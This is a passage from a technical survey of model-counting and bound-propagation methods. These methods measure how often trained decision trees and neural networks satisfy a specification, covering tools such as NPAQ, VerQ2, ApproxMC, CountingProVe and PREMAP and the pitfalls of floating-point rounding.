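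Multiplication forces the network to round. To multiply 2.75 by 0.1875, it multiplies 44 by 3 to get 132, divides by 16 to get 8.25, and rounds to 8, which represents 0.5. VerQ2 expresses this rounding with whole numbers only. The rounded result is n exactly when

16n − 8 ≤ 132 < 16n + 8

and n = 8 is the only whole number that fits. Because the formula includes the rounding, it describes the arithmetic of the quantized network and not an idealised version of it.

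VerQ2 uses symbolic execution instead of producing CNF. For each hidden neuron, it considers three cases: the result is zero, the largest value that eight bits allow, or something in between. Thirty hidden neurons allow 3³⁰ combinations, about 200 trillion, but a solver discards those that no input can produce. VerQ2 then counts the whole-number solutions for each remaining combination.

| Tool | Trained models | Encoding | Largest sizes tested |
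|---|---|---|---|
| MCML | decision trees with binary inputs | CNF, no helper variables for the tree | all four counts for trees with 196 inputs |
| NPAQ | binarized networks | CNF with helper variables | 53,010 parameters, three internal blocks, 100 inputs (MNIST) |
| BNNQuanalyst | binarized networks | decision diagrams | 200 hidden neurons, four internal blocks, 784 inputs |
| VerQ2 | 8-bit fixed-point networks | whole-number constraints | 70 hidden neurons, 22 inputs of which 11 could vary (Parkinson's data) |

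These sizes are not a fair ranking of the tools, because the specifications and input regions also differed. NPAQ encoded each property in under a minute, so encoding was not its bottleneck. It finished counting solutions for 97.1% of its 1,056 formulas within 24 hours. An earlier method based on decision diagrams had handled networks with at most 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

VerQ2's results also depended on the number of violations, because it lists them one at a time and so takes longer on regions with many. Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests with a limit of 30 minutes each, and 119 gave an exact result. The region contained no violations in 114 of those tests and at least one in the other five. In the remaining 41 tests, VerQ2 could give only an upper bound on the satisfaction rate.

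### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, for example by averaging them. Törnblom's *VoTE* splits the ensemble's input domain into sets of points that all receive the same output, then checks each set against the requirement. Each combination of one leaf from every tree defines a candidate set. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have about a trillion combinations, although many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other.

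VoTE's checks give a yes-or-no answer for each set, but the same splitting could provide a satisfaction rate. If every test in the trees compares one input with a threshold, each combination of leaves covers a box, whose volume is the product of its side lengths. Dividing the total volume of the failing boxes by the volume of the domain would give the violation rate for continuous inputs, without a grid or a count of floating-point numbers.

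### Where the route through C stopped

QuantifyML's formulas for MNIST could become too large for the counters. Setting 10% of the pixels to fixed values let CBMC work out part of the arithmetic in advance. This removed 51.37% of the variables and 53.08% of the clauses, but the counters still could not finish.

About 706 of the 784 pixels remained free, so even with two values per pixel the region contains 2⁷⁰⁶ images. A counter can handle that many only if it can split the formula into parts and solve them separately, and there are few such parts when the model combines hundreds of pixels in one sum. Fixing more pixels would eventually make the count feasible, but the result would describe a smaller region.

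### Does the formula describe the model that runs?

A formula encodes one kind of arithmetic, and the deployed model may use another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* illustrates this with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output. It divides x by 1 + |x|, and in exact arithmetic its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. A count based on exact arithmetic would therefore find no violations of the rule "a larger input never gives a smaller output", even though the running code violates it.

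CBMC models the rounding in C programs bit by bit, so QuantifyML's formulas can capture such effects. But the C program is a translation of the trained model and may round differently. TensorFlow, which Keras commonly runs on, normally calculates with 32-bit numbers, and a C version that used 64-bit numbers would give different rounding. The same problem can occur with decision trees, because scikit-learn converts each input to 32 bits and then compares it with a 64-bit threshold. If both the input and the threshold are 0.1, the conversion makes the input very slightly larger than the threshold, so the library takes the "greater than" branch, whereas a C program that kept the input in 64 bits would take the other one.

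The order of operations also affects the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Working from left to right and rounding down gives 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

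Szász and colleagues prove that a correct guarantee about the mathematical network need not hold for the deployed one. They treat the deployed network's output as the set of all possible results, and consider an input safe only if every result in the set is safe. An analyst could define the satisfaction rate the same way, or could instead weight each input by how often the network handles it correctly, which requires knowing how often each order of operations occurs.

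For most networks the effect on the rate is probably small, since rounding can change a label only where two scores are almost equal. But Szász and colleagues show that someone can deliberately build a network whose deployed behaviour differs arbitrarily from its mathematical behaviour. They identify fixed-point arithmetic as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits. Binarized networks are also less vulnerable to these errors. In the neuron above, the possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The closest to the threshold of −0.87 is −1, which is 0.13 away, far more than any rounding error.

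The verification software can introduce errors too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight automated verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools differed widely, and the study tested yes-or-no verdicts, not counts. But any error in how a tool models arithmetic would also affect its counts, and a wrong count is harder to notice because a user can expose a false counterexample by running it on the model but can't check a total of 10⁹⁴ that way.

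### Checks on an encoding

The simplest check is to count all the inputs in the region, with no condition on the output, and compare the total with the region's known size. For grids on seven nodes, it should be 2⁴⁹. A lower total suggests that an input is missing from the formula or that a loop bound is too low, and a higher total suggests that helper variables are being counted. The counts for each label should also add up to the size of the region. If they add up to more, the formula may be giving two labels to inputs with tied scores, whereas deployed code usually picks whichever tied label comes first in the list.

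A user can then compare the formula with the deployed model. For a randomly chosen input, the user fixes the input bits in the formula and runs a SAT solver. The formula should have a solution with the label that the deployed model gives, and none with any other label. If 3,000 random inputs produce no mismatch, the formula and the model disagree on less than about 0.1% of the region, with 95% confidence. That bound is too loose when the violation rate is one in a million, so the user should also test inputs close to the thresholds, where rounding matters most. The user can also generate some violations with the solver and run them on the deployed model.

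Another option is to fix all but 16 input bits. This leaves 65,536 inputs, few enough to run every one through the model and compare the total with the counter's answer.

Users can work out the count for some formulas by hand. In an irreflexive relation no node relates to itself, so on five nodes five of the 25 entries must be 0 and the other 20 are free, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, relations. Usman and colleagues report this number from their exact counter but 2,686,976 from the approximate one, more than two and a half times as many. For reflexive relations, where the same five entries must be 1, both counters returned 1,048,576. The mismatch is a reason to recheck any result that depends on the formula or the approximate counter, because it does not show which was at fault.

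## Counting the solutions exactly or approximately

A single decision tree often needs no model counter. If every test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with one interval of allowed values for each feature. If the input region is also a box, the number of its inputs that reach the leaf is the product of the widths of the overlaps between the two boxes' intervals. Adding these products over all leaves with the same label gives the exact count for that label.

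Suppose a tree reads two pixels, x and y, with brightness from 0 to 255. It outputs 1 if x is at least 128 and y is at most 63, and 0 otherwise. The original image has x = 128, y = 65 and label 0, and each pixel may change by up to 5 levels, so the region contains 11 × 11 = 121 inputs.

| Leaf | Overlap with the region | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 127 | x from 123 to 127, y from 60 to 70 | 5 × 11 = 55 | 0 |
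| x ≥ 128, y ≤ 63 | x from 128 to 133, y from 60 to 63 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 1 |
| x ≥ 128, y ≥ 64 | x from 128 to 133, y from 64 to 70 | 6 × 7 = 42 | 0 |

The tree keeps the correct label on 97 of the 121 inputs, a satisfaction rate of 80.2%. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the same calculation takes fewer than 784,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

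The method also handles some unequal weights. Using the length of each interval instead of the number of values in it gives a volume, which avoids the problem with floating-point counts. Using the probability of each interval gives a rate for the operational profile if the inputs are independent. To compare two trees, an analyst can intersect every leaf of one with every leaf of the other and add up the overlaps where the labels differ. Two trees with 500 leaves each have 250,000 pairs of leaves to check, so MCML's diff measure doesn't require a counter for trees of this size.

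Some regions that are not boxes are still easy. If the region contains all black-or-white images within k flips of an original, and a leaf fixes d of the n pixels, of which j differ from the original, the leaf contains

C(n−d, 0) + C(n−d, 1) + … + C(n−d, k−j)

images from the region, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pixels from n. If j is greater than k, it contains none.

Adding up boxes works because no input reaches two leaves. In a model that answers "yes" when any of several rules applies, the boxes can overlap, so adding them up would count some inputs more than once. *Approximate Model Counting*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, describes a solution that Karp and Luby found in 1983. The program picks a rule with probability proportional to the size of its box, draws a random input from that box, and records a hit only if no earlier rule covers the input. The share of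 hits, multiplied by the sum of the box sizes, estimates the size of the union. With m rules, the share of hits is at least 1/m, so hits are common enough to measure. For 20 rules, tens of thousands of draws are enough to estimate the size within 5% with 95% confidence.

Three common extensions make the problem hard again:

- A ground-truth predicate relates the inputs to each other. It is easy to find how many grids reach a leaf, but not how many of them are transitive.
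- In a tree ensemble, the number of leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.
- In a neural network, a neuron compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold, so the border between labels runs diagonally through the region and the pieces are not boxes.

### Exact counting

Exact counters combine a few ideas, which a formula with six variables is enough to show:

(x ∨ a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (x ∨ d ∨ e)

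The counter picks a variable, counts the solutions for each of its two values and adds the results. If x is 1, only (b ∨ c) remains to be satisfied. It has three solutions, and a, d and e are free, so this branch has 3 × 2³ = 24 solutions.

If x is 0, the formula becomes (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (d ∨ e). The last clause shares no variable with the others, so the counter can count its three solutions separately and multiply the results. For the other two clauses, the counter branches on a. Setting a to 1 leaves (b ∨ c), which the counter has already solved, so it reuses the stored count of 3. Setting a to 0 forces b to be 1 and leaves c free, which gives 2 more. The x = 0 branch therefore has (3 + 2) × 3 = 15 solutions, and the whole formula has 39 out of a possible 64.

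If the counter records these steps, they form a decision diagram in which some nodes add and others multiply. An analyst can then change the weights without repeating the search. For example, if each variable is independently 1 with probability 0.9, one pass through the diagram gives a 98.8% probability that the formula is true, compared with 60.9% when all inputs have equal weight.

For projected counting, the program can branch on the trained model's inputs before the helper variables. Once it has fixed all the inputs, it only needs to check whether any setting of the helper variables completes the solution. It adds one to the count if at least one setting does, and zero if none does.

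The savings depend on the formula splitting into parts or producing the same subproblem repeatedly. Formulas for neural networks rarely split, but stored results can still help if all the weights are +1 or −1, because many input combinations then have the same partial sum. With arbitrary floating-point weights, nearly every combination can have a different partial sum.

The exact counter in the MCML study is ProjMC. It divides a formula into cases that share no solutions and adds their counts. It also uses stored results and splitting.

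### Approximate counting

Approximate counters estimate the number of solutions from a small random part of them, selected with parity constraints. Each constraint covers a random subset of the inputs and requires the number of 1s among them to be either odd or even, also chosen at random. Each solution has a one-in-two chance of meeting the constraint. Whether one solution meets it is independent of whether any other given solution does, which keeps the parts similar in size.

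The condition "at least two of the inputs a, b, c and d are 1" has 11 solutions. Suppose the random subsets are {a, b, d} and {b, c}. They divide the solutions into four cells:

| 1s among a, b, d | 1s among b, c | Solutions (abcd) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd | odd | 0011, 1010, 1101 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| odd | even | 0110, 1111 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| even | odd | 0101, 1100, 1011 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| even | even | 1001, 0111, 1110 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

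The counter examines only one of these cells. It adds the two constraints to the formula, uses a SAT solver to find solutions one at a time until none remain, and multiplies their number by four. The average of the four possible estimates is exactly 11, but a single run can return 8. The counter therefore repeats the procedure with new random constraints and returns the median.

In ApproxMC, the most widely used tool of this kind, the user chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. If N is the true number of solutions, the returned count c satisfies

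N ÷ (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) × N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 for NPAQ, which were common defaults. At these settings, the count is between 56% and 180% of the true number at least 80% of the time. NPAQ finished about 1,025 counts, so the guarantee alone would allow roughly 200 of them to fall outside that range.

The tolerance determines how small a cell must be. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, give the limit on the number of solutions in a cell as

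9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

ApproxMC adds parity constraints until the cell they define contains fewer solutions than a limit, which is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1. If the original formula already has fewer solutions than the limit, ApproxMC returns the exact number without adding any constraints. A count of zero violations therefore proves that none exist in the region, as long as the software and the encoding are correct.

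Taking the median of more runs gives higher confidence. Chakraborty and colleagues put the chance that one run misses the tolerance at no more than 36%. The median of nine runs can miss only if at least five of them do, which happens less than 19% of the time. Reducing the median's chance of missing to 1% takes nearly 70 runs.

Projection also speeds up approximate counting by shortening the random parity constraints, each of which contains half of the available variables on average. In Alloy's formula for equivalence relations on 20 nodes, restricting the constraints to the input variables reduces their average length from about 9,300 variables to 200. Even 200 is too many to write directly in CNF, because a parity constraint on n variables needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses unless the encoder adds helper variables. ApproxMC avoids this by using CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that handles parity constraints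 separately with Gaussian elimination.

### How the two compare in practice

In the MCML paper, Usman and colleagues ran both counters on that formula, with symmetry breaking on. ProjMC found the exact count, 10,946, in 351.1 seconds. ApproxMC returned 11,264 in 17.8 seconds, which was about 20 times as fast but 2.9% too high. Its answer equals 44 × 2⁸, which suggests that it used eight parity constraints to divide the solutions into 256 cells and found 44 in the cell it counted. Based on the exact count, the average is 42.8 solutions per cell.

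With symmetry breaking, the published approximate counts were within about 1% of the exact ones for half of the 16 properties, and the worst was 10.6% too high. Without symmetry breaking, both counters finished for 12 properties, and the error was at most about 12% for 11 of them. The exception is the mismatched count for irreflexive relations from the previous section, which is outside the tolerance if the study used ε = 0.8. A guarantee with 80% confidence does not rule out such an error, but since all the other counts were so close, a mistake in the formula or the table is also plausible.

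For total orders on 13 nodes with symmetry breaking off, ProjMC did not finish within the 5,000-second limit, while ApproxMC estimated about 5.50 billion solutions. A total order ranks the nodes, so the true count is 13!, or about 6.23 billion. The estimate was therefore 11.6% too low. For three other properties, neither counter finished.

### Turning approximate counts into a rate

Errors in two counts can produce a larger error in their ratio. Suppose a region has V violating and S satisfying inputs, and a counter estimates both within a factor of 1 + ε. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the estimated ratio of V to S can be wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)², which is 3.24 for ε = 0.8.

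If the total size of the region is known, it is usually better to count only the violations and divide by the total. The error in the violation rate is then at most a factor of 1 + ε. The table shows the violation rates that each approach could produce with ε = 0.8, when all counts are within tolerance:

| True violation rate | Count violations, divide by the total | Count both sides | Count satisfying inputs, subtract from the total |
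|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% to 0.18% | 0.03% to 0.32% | 0% to 44.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% to 18% | 3.3% to 26.5% | 0% to 50% |
| 50% | 27.8% to 90% | 23.6% to 76.4% | 10% to 72.2% |

When violations are rare, the worst choice is to count the satisfying inputs and subtract from the total, because the error is proportional to that large count and is therefore large relative to the small difference. Counting only the violations gives the narrowest range when the true violation rate is below about 40%. If satisfying inputs are rarer, the analyst should count those instead. When the two counts are nearly equal, none of these ranges is narrow, and the analyst needs a smaller ε, an exact counter or random sampling.

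Counting both sides also lowers the confidence. If each count has a 20% chance of falling outside its tolerance, the chance that both fall within it may be as low as 60%. For an F1-score or an accuracy figure calculated from four counts, this simple bound drops to 20%.

Analysts can often avoid these extra approximate counts. For a decision tree and a box-shaped region, the leaf sum gives the exact number of inputs that the tree labels positive. That number is the denominator of precision, so precision needs only one approximate count, of either true or false positives. The denominator of recall depends only on the ground-truth predicate, so an analyst can count it once and reuse it for every model. The denominator for a rule with a precondition doesn't involve the trained model either, and an exact counter may handle it even if it can't handle the model's formula.

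Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, divided one approximate count by another to test ANCHOR, a tool that explains a prediction by naming a few features that supposedly determine it. The precision of an explanation is the share of inputs with those features that receive the same prediction. They used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, and argued that this was accurate enough because earlier experiments had found an error of only 0.037 and their own preliminary tests of quotients gave similar results. This is a reasonable argument about typical results, and the MCML counts mostly support it. But the quotient is only guaranteed to within a factor of 3.24, so a measured precision of 30% could correspond to a true value anywhere from 9% to 97%. Counting the denominator exactly would have narrowed this range. The denominator is the number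 of inputs that match the explanation, which doesn't depend on the network because the network gives every input some label.

### Can users trust the counters?

Counters are complicated programs, and some have returned wrong answers on tiny formulas. In *TestMC*, Usman, Wang and Khurshid (2020) tested four counters by running each formula through all four and comparing the results. They used about 6.65 million small formulas, 10 million random ones and 203 larger ones from software design.

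For the formula (p ∨ q) projected onto p, the counter Ganak returned 3, although p has only two possible values. For p ∧ ¬p, which has no solutions, the counter dSharp returned 1. ProjMC crashed on a formula with 1,794 variables. The developers of Ganak and ProjMC fixed the errors, but the dSharp developers decided that their counter's error did not need a fix. The tests found no errors in ApproxMC.

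Tan and colleagues later wrote a formal proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also changed the counter to produce a certificate for each run. Along the way, they found problems that no user had reported: a bug in how CryptoMiniSat handled parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits, random seeds that could cause an endless loop, and minor flaws in the original mathematical analysis.

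The certificate can be much shorter than the run. To confirm that a cell contains exactly 44 solutions, a checker substitutes each one into the formula and then verifies a proof that there is no 45th. Each repetition therefore needs only one proof that no more solutions exist, even though the counter may have called the solver hundreds of times. With the same time and memory limits as the counter, the checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that had produced certificates. Users still have to trust the source of the random bits.

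Exact counts can also have certificates, and Tan and colleagues name two proof systems for them, MICE and CPOG. MICE checks the steps of the search, while other systems check an annotated version of the decision diagram that the search produces. Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026) show that, after moderate changes, MICE and one diagram-based system are equivalent, and that both closely match what current exact counters do. Either kind of certificate confirms how many solutions the formula has, but would not detect a mistake in translating the trained model into that formula.

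### Current speed

Since 2020, developers have compared their solvers in the Model Counting Competition. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes separate tracks for plain, weighted and projected counting, and one that combines weights with projection. The combined track is the closest to measuring a satisfaction rate under an operational profile. Seven to nine solvers took part.

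*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) reports tests of a new version of Ganak on 1,600 formulas from past competitions. Ganak solved 1,121 of them within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier counter. "Probabilistic exact" means that the count is exact with a stated probability. To save memory, Ganak stores a short fingerprint of each subproblem, so the count may be wrong if two different subproblems share a fingerprint.

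Approximate counters are also improving. *Towards Realtime Approximate Counting* presents ApproxMC7, which needs one fourteenth as many solver calls as ApproxMC when the user accepts a fixed, fairly loose tolerance. In tests on 2,247 formulas, it was about twice as fast as ApproxMC and solved 271 more. This could help robustness studies, which need a separate count for every central image.

Another tool, pact, skips the usual translation into CNF. *Approximate SMT Counting* (2025) describes how pact applies random hashing to formulas about bit vectors and floating-point numbers, using multiplication as well as parity to form the cells. Pact could replace part of the translation from C programs to CNF, but it counts bit patterns, so analysts would still have to weight floating-point inputs.

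Competition results are only a rough guide to how a counter will perform on formulas from trained models. Shaw and Meel (2024) compared six leading counters on formulas from 11 kinds of application and found that performance varied significantly from one kind to another. An analyst with many similar models to measure should therefore try several counters on a few of the formulas before choosing one.

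## Bounding the rate for networks with continuous inputs

Many networks take inputs such as speeds, distances and angles, which can have any value within a range. For these networks, the satisfaction rate should be a share of the input region's volume rather than of the floating-point numbers in it, because those numbers are unevenly spaced. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantitative property by an input region I, a set of allowed outputs O and a proportion p. A network satisfies the property if its satisfaction rate by volume is at least p.

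The running example is a square car park with four equal lots, where a small network must name the lot containing a given point. If I is the area of lot 1 and p is 0.9, the network must answer "lot 1" on at least 90% of that area. If the inputs follow a probability distribution, the probability of each part of the region replaces its volume.

The methods below avoid the expensive translation into CNF and instead analyse the network's behaviour over whole boxes of inputs at a time.

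### Splitting until every box is pure

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues needs only an ordinary yes-or-no verifier. It starts with the whole input region as one box:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If it does not, the violation rate in the box is 0%.
2. Ask whether the box contains an input that meets the specification. If it does not, the violation rate in the box is 100%.
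3. If the box contains both, split it into two equal parts and repeat the procedure on each.

The violation rate is the total size of the 100% boxes divided by the size of the region. The verifier has to answer every query correctly, because one that sometimes returns no answer can make the count too high.

The paper illustrates the algorithm with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the specification that the output must not be negative. For the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons compute 5 and −1. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 5 and 0. The output is then −5, which violates the specification. With steps of 0.01, a grid over the inputs has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The algorithm finds that 8,951 of them violate the specification, a rate of 87.7%.

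On a grid the algorithm always finishes, because a box with a single point is pure. Marzari and colleagues say that the method does not require a grid if the verifier can handle continuous values. Without one, however, the splitting may never end. Suppose a model with two inputs between 0 and 1 violates its specification whenever x + y is greater than 1.5. The true violation rate is 12.5%, but the border runs diagonally, so some boxes always contain both kinds of input. If each round splits every undecided box into quarters, and we ignore single points because they have no area, the results are:

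| Round | Undecided boxes | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% to 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3% to 18.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 9.4% to 15.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 10.9% to 14.1% |

The lower limit is the total area of the boxes known to violate the specification, and the upper limit adds the area of the undecided boxes. An analyst can stop at any round and still have a correct interval.

### CountingProVe's random lower bound

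Marzari and colleagues also developed CountingProVe, which examines only small, randomly chosen parts of the region. Each run works as follows:

1. Sample violating inputs from the current box.
2. Split the box at their median along one input, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
3. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for the exact algorithm.

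After s splits, the run's estimate is

2ˢ⁻ᵝ × (violation rate in the last box) × (last box's share of the region)

For example, if three splits leave a box with 10% of the region's volume, and 40% of that box violates the specification, the estimate before the correction for β is 8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 32%.

Every violating input has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of surviving the coin flips, so multiplying by 2ˢ makes the estimate correct on average, even if the splits are badly placed. The factor 2⁻ᵝ then lowers the average to slightly below the true rate. Because the estimate is never negative, the probability that it exceeds the true rate is at most 2⁻ᵝ. CountingProVe repeats the run t times and returns the smallest estimate, which is too high only if every run's estimate is too high. This happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵝᵗ. The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower limit is correct with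 probability at least 99.2%.

To get an upper limit, CountingProVe applies the same procedure to the inputs that meet the specification and subtracts the result from 100%. The paper reports the same confidence for the whole interval as for each limit, but the argument guarantees only 98.4% confidence that both limits hold.

Marzari and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each:

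| Inputs | Exact algorithm | CountingProVe | Width of its interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (three networks) | 196 to 234 minutes | 34 to 45 minutes | 2.9 to 3.4 points |
| 5 (three networks) | unfinished after 24 hours | 121 to 124 minutes | 3.6 to 4.8 points |
| 10 (one network) | unfinished after 24 hours | 300 minutes | 3.0 points |

The next test used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The specification was that "clear of conflict" must never receive the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The exact algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on any of the 34 networks tested. CountingProVe took 242 minutes on average and returned intervals for the violation rate with an average width of 2.83 percentage points. For network 2.7, for example, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%.

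The paper converts that lower limit into at least 23,547 violating points on a grid with steps of 0.001. This is 2.35% of 1,001², the size of a grid with two inputs, so the count is far too low for a network with five inputs, though the percentage is unaffected.

CountingProVe is poorly suited to rare violations. With β = 0.02, it multiplies even a perfect satisfaction rate by about 0.986, so the upper limit on the violation rate typically stays above 1.4%. For a rule that Marzari and colleagues say all the ACAS Xu networks obey, the upper limits were between 2.3% and 2.9%. On the original rule, the interval for network 3.3 was 0% to 2.54%. The paper lists this network among those that break the rule, but a yes-or-no verifier proved in 74 seconds that it has no violations.

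Plain random sampling can also provide a high-confidence interval. About 13,000 inputs are enough for an interval 2.83 percentage points wide at 99% confidence, and a network as small as ACAS Xu can process them in less than a second. CountingProVe's four hours are therefore hard to justify if an analyst only wants the percentage. The stronger reason to use a verifier is to obtain bounds that are certain.

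### Branch and bound on probabilities

Guaranteed limits usually come from bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, treats these ranges as independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how this can make the calculated ranges too wide. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

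The method CROWN avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the original inputs. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. For example, if a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is at most 0.75 × (z + 1) and at least αz for any α from 0 to 1. The lines fit more closely when the range of z is narrow, so splitting a box usually improves the bounds.

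*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses such bounds to measure probabilities. Its algorithm, PV, expresses the specification as a number that must be at least zero. If the lower bound of that number over a box is at least zero, the whole box meets the specification, and PV adds the box's probability to the lower limit of the satisfaction rate. If the upper bound is below zero, PV subtracts the box's probability from the upper limit. It splits the remaining boxes and processes many of them in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

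PV can stop as soon as the limits are tight enough to answer the analyst's question. In a fairness test, for example, the analyst might ask whether a network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. If the limits on the approval rate are 42% to 45% for the disadvantaged group and 50% to 52% for the advantaged group, the ratio is at least 42 ÷ 52, or about 81%, so the network passes.

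In a study of ACAS Xu's robustness, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that another tool, FairSquare, could not solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound and that it eventually settles every question, given suitable splitting rules and mild conditions.

### Choosing better places to cut

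Splitting every box in the middle wastes work when the border between satisfying and violating inputs lies elsewhere. To place cuts better, the method of Li and colleagues repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability, runs sample inputs from it through the network, and favours those whose outputs are close to the specification's threshold. It fits a regression tree to these samples, and the tree's leaves become the new boxes. CROWN then checks whether each box is pure, meaning that its inputs all satisfy or all violate the specification. Bad samples can lead to poor cuts but not to a wrong interval, because a box counts towards the interval's bounds only after CROWN has proved it pure.

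The inputs in these tests follow Gaussian distributions. If they are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one factor per input:

½ × [erf((b − μ) ÷ (σ√2)) − erf((a − μ) ÷ (σ√2))]

Here a and b are the ends of the interval for that input, μ and σ are the input's mean and standard deviation, and erf is the error function. If the inputs are correlated, the method first rotates and rescales the space to make them independent.

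On nine ACAS Xu networks, the final intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute in parallel. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through the network, produced intervals 4.6 to 12.0 points wide in 145 to 747 seconds. Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

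That timeout does not contradict PV's 21 seconds, because the tests measured different properties and Li and colleagues required the program to continue until every undecided box had a probability of at most 0.001%. Their intervals are also not directly comparable with those from CountingProVe, which weights all inputs equally. The papers also describe the rule differently. Marzari and colleagues say "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, while Li and colleagues say it must not get the lowest, which would make it the chosen advisory.

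### Approximating the preimage

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides that can run diagonally. A single polytope describes the violating triangle in the x + y example exactly, which no finite number of boxes can do.

PREMAP finds the polytopes with the same kind of linear bounds. Suppose an output is allowed when f(x) ≥ 0, and CROWN-style bounds guarantee that f(x) ≥ Ax + b throughout a box. Every input in the box with Ax + b ≥ 0 then produces an allowed output. These inputs form a polytope inside the preimage, and its volume gives a lower limit for the satisfaction rate. The linear upper bound gives a larger polytope that contains every allowed input in the box, and its volume gives an upper limit. PREMAP chooses the slopes α to bring the polytope's volume as close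 as possible to the preimage's, whereas ordinary verifiers choose them to improve the bound at the worst input in the box.

When the two approximations are still too far apart, PREMAP splits the region by an input or by whether a chosen neuron is active. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, better rules for choosing which input to split roughly halved the computation time of their previous version at the same precision. However, polytope volumes are harder to calculate than box volumes, especially with many inputs.

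Computing an exact preimage is possible but slow. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the exact method divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In a test on VCAS, another set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method needed an average of 131 polytopes and 6,352 seconds. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 12.8 seconds.

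### When the input distribution is uncertain

These calculations all assume that the analyst knows the input distribution. Suppose two sensor readings each have a 10% chance of being in a dangerous range. If they are independent, both are in that range 1% of the time, but if the analyst doesn't know how they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* carries this uncertainty through the calculation. An interval belief structure lists value ranges for one input, each with a lowest and a highest possible probability. An imprecise copula sets limits on how the inputs may depend on each other. At each layer, the method combines every range of one variable with every range of the others, calculates the resulting output ranges, and bounds the probability of each combination. With ReLU,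 it merges all the ranges that might become zero. The final ranges that lie entirely within the allowed outputs give the lower limit on the satisfaction rate, and those that overlap the allowed outputs at all give the upper limit.

The bounds hold for every input distribution that fits the available information. But ten neurons with ten ranges each produce ten billion combinations, and the number of ranges grows after each layer. The paper proposes merging ranges to keep the calculation manageable. It does not include an implementation, so it reports no benchmark results or running times.

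### Sound bounds and bounds that probably hold

A sound bound is always correct, provided that the software has no errors and accounts for rounding. More computation only narrows the interval. Boetius and colleagues call a method "probably sound" if its results are correct only with a stated probability, so its interval may be wrong, and the output doesn't show when it is. PV, the regression-tree method and PREMAP's approximations are sound, while CountingProVe's limits are probably sound.

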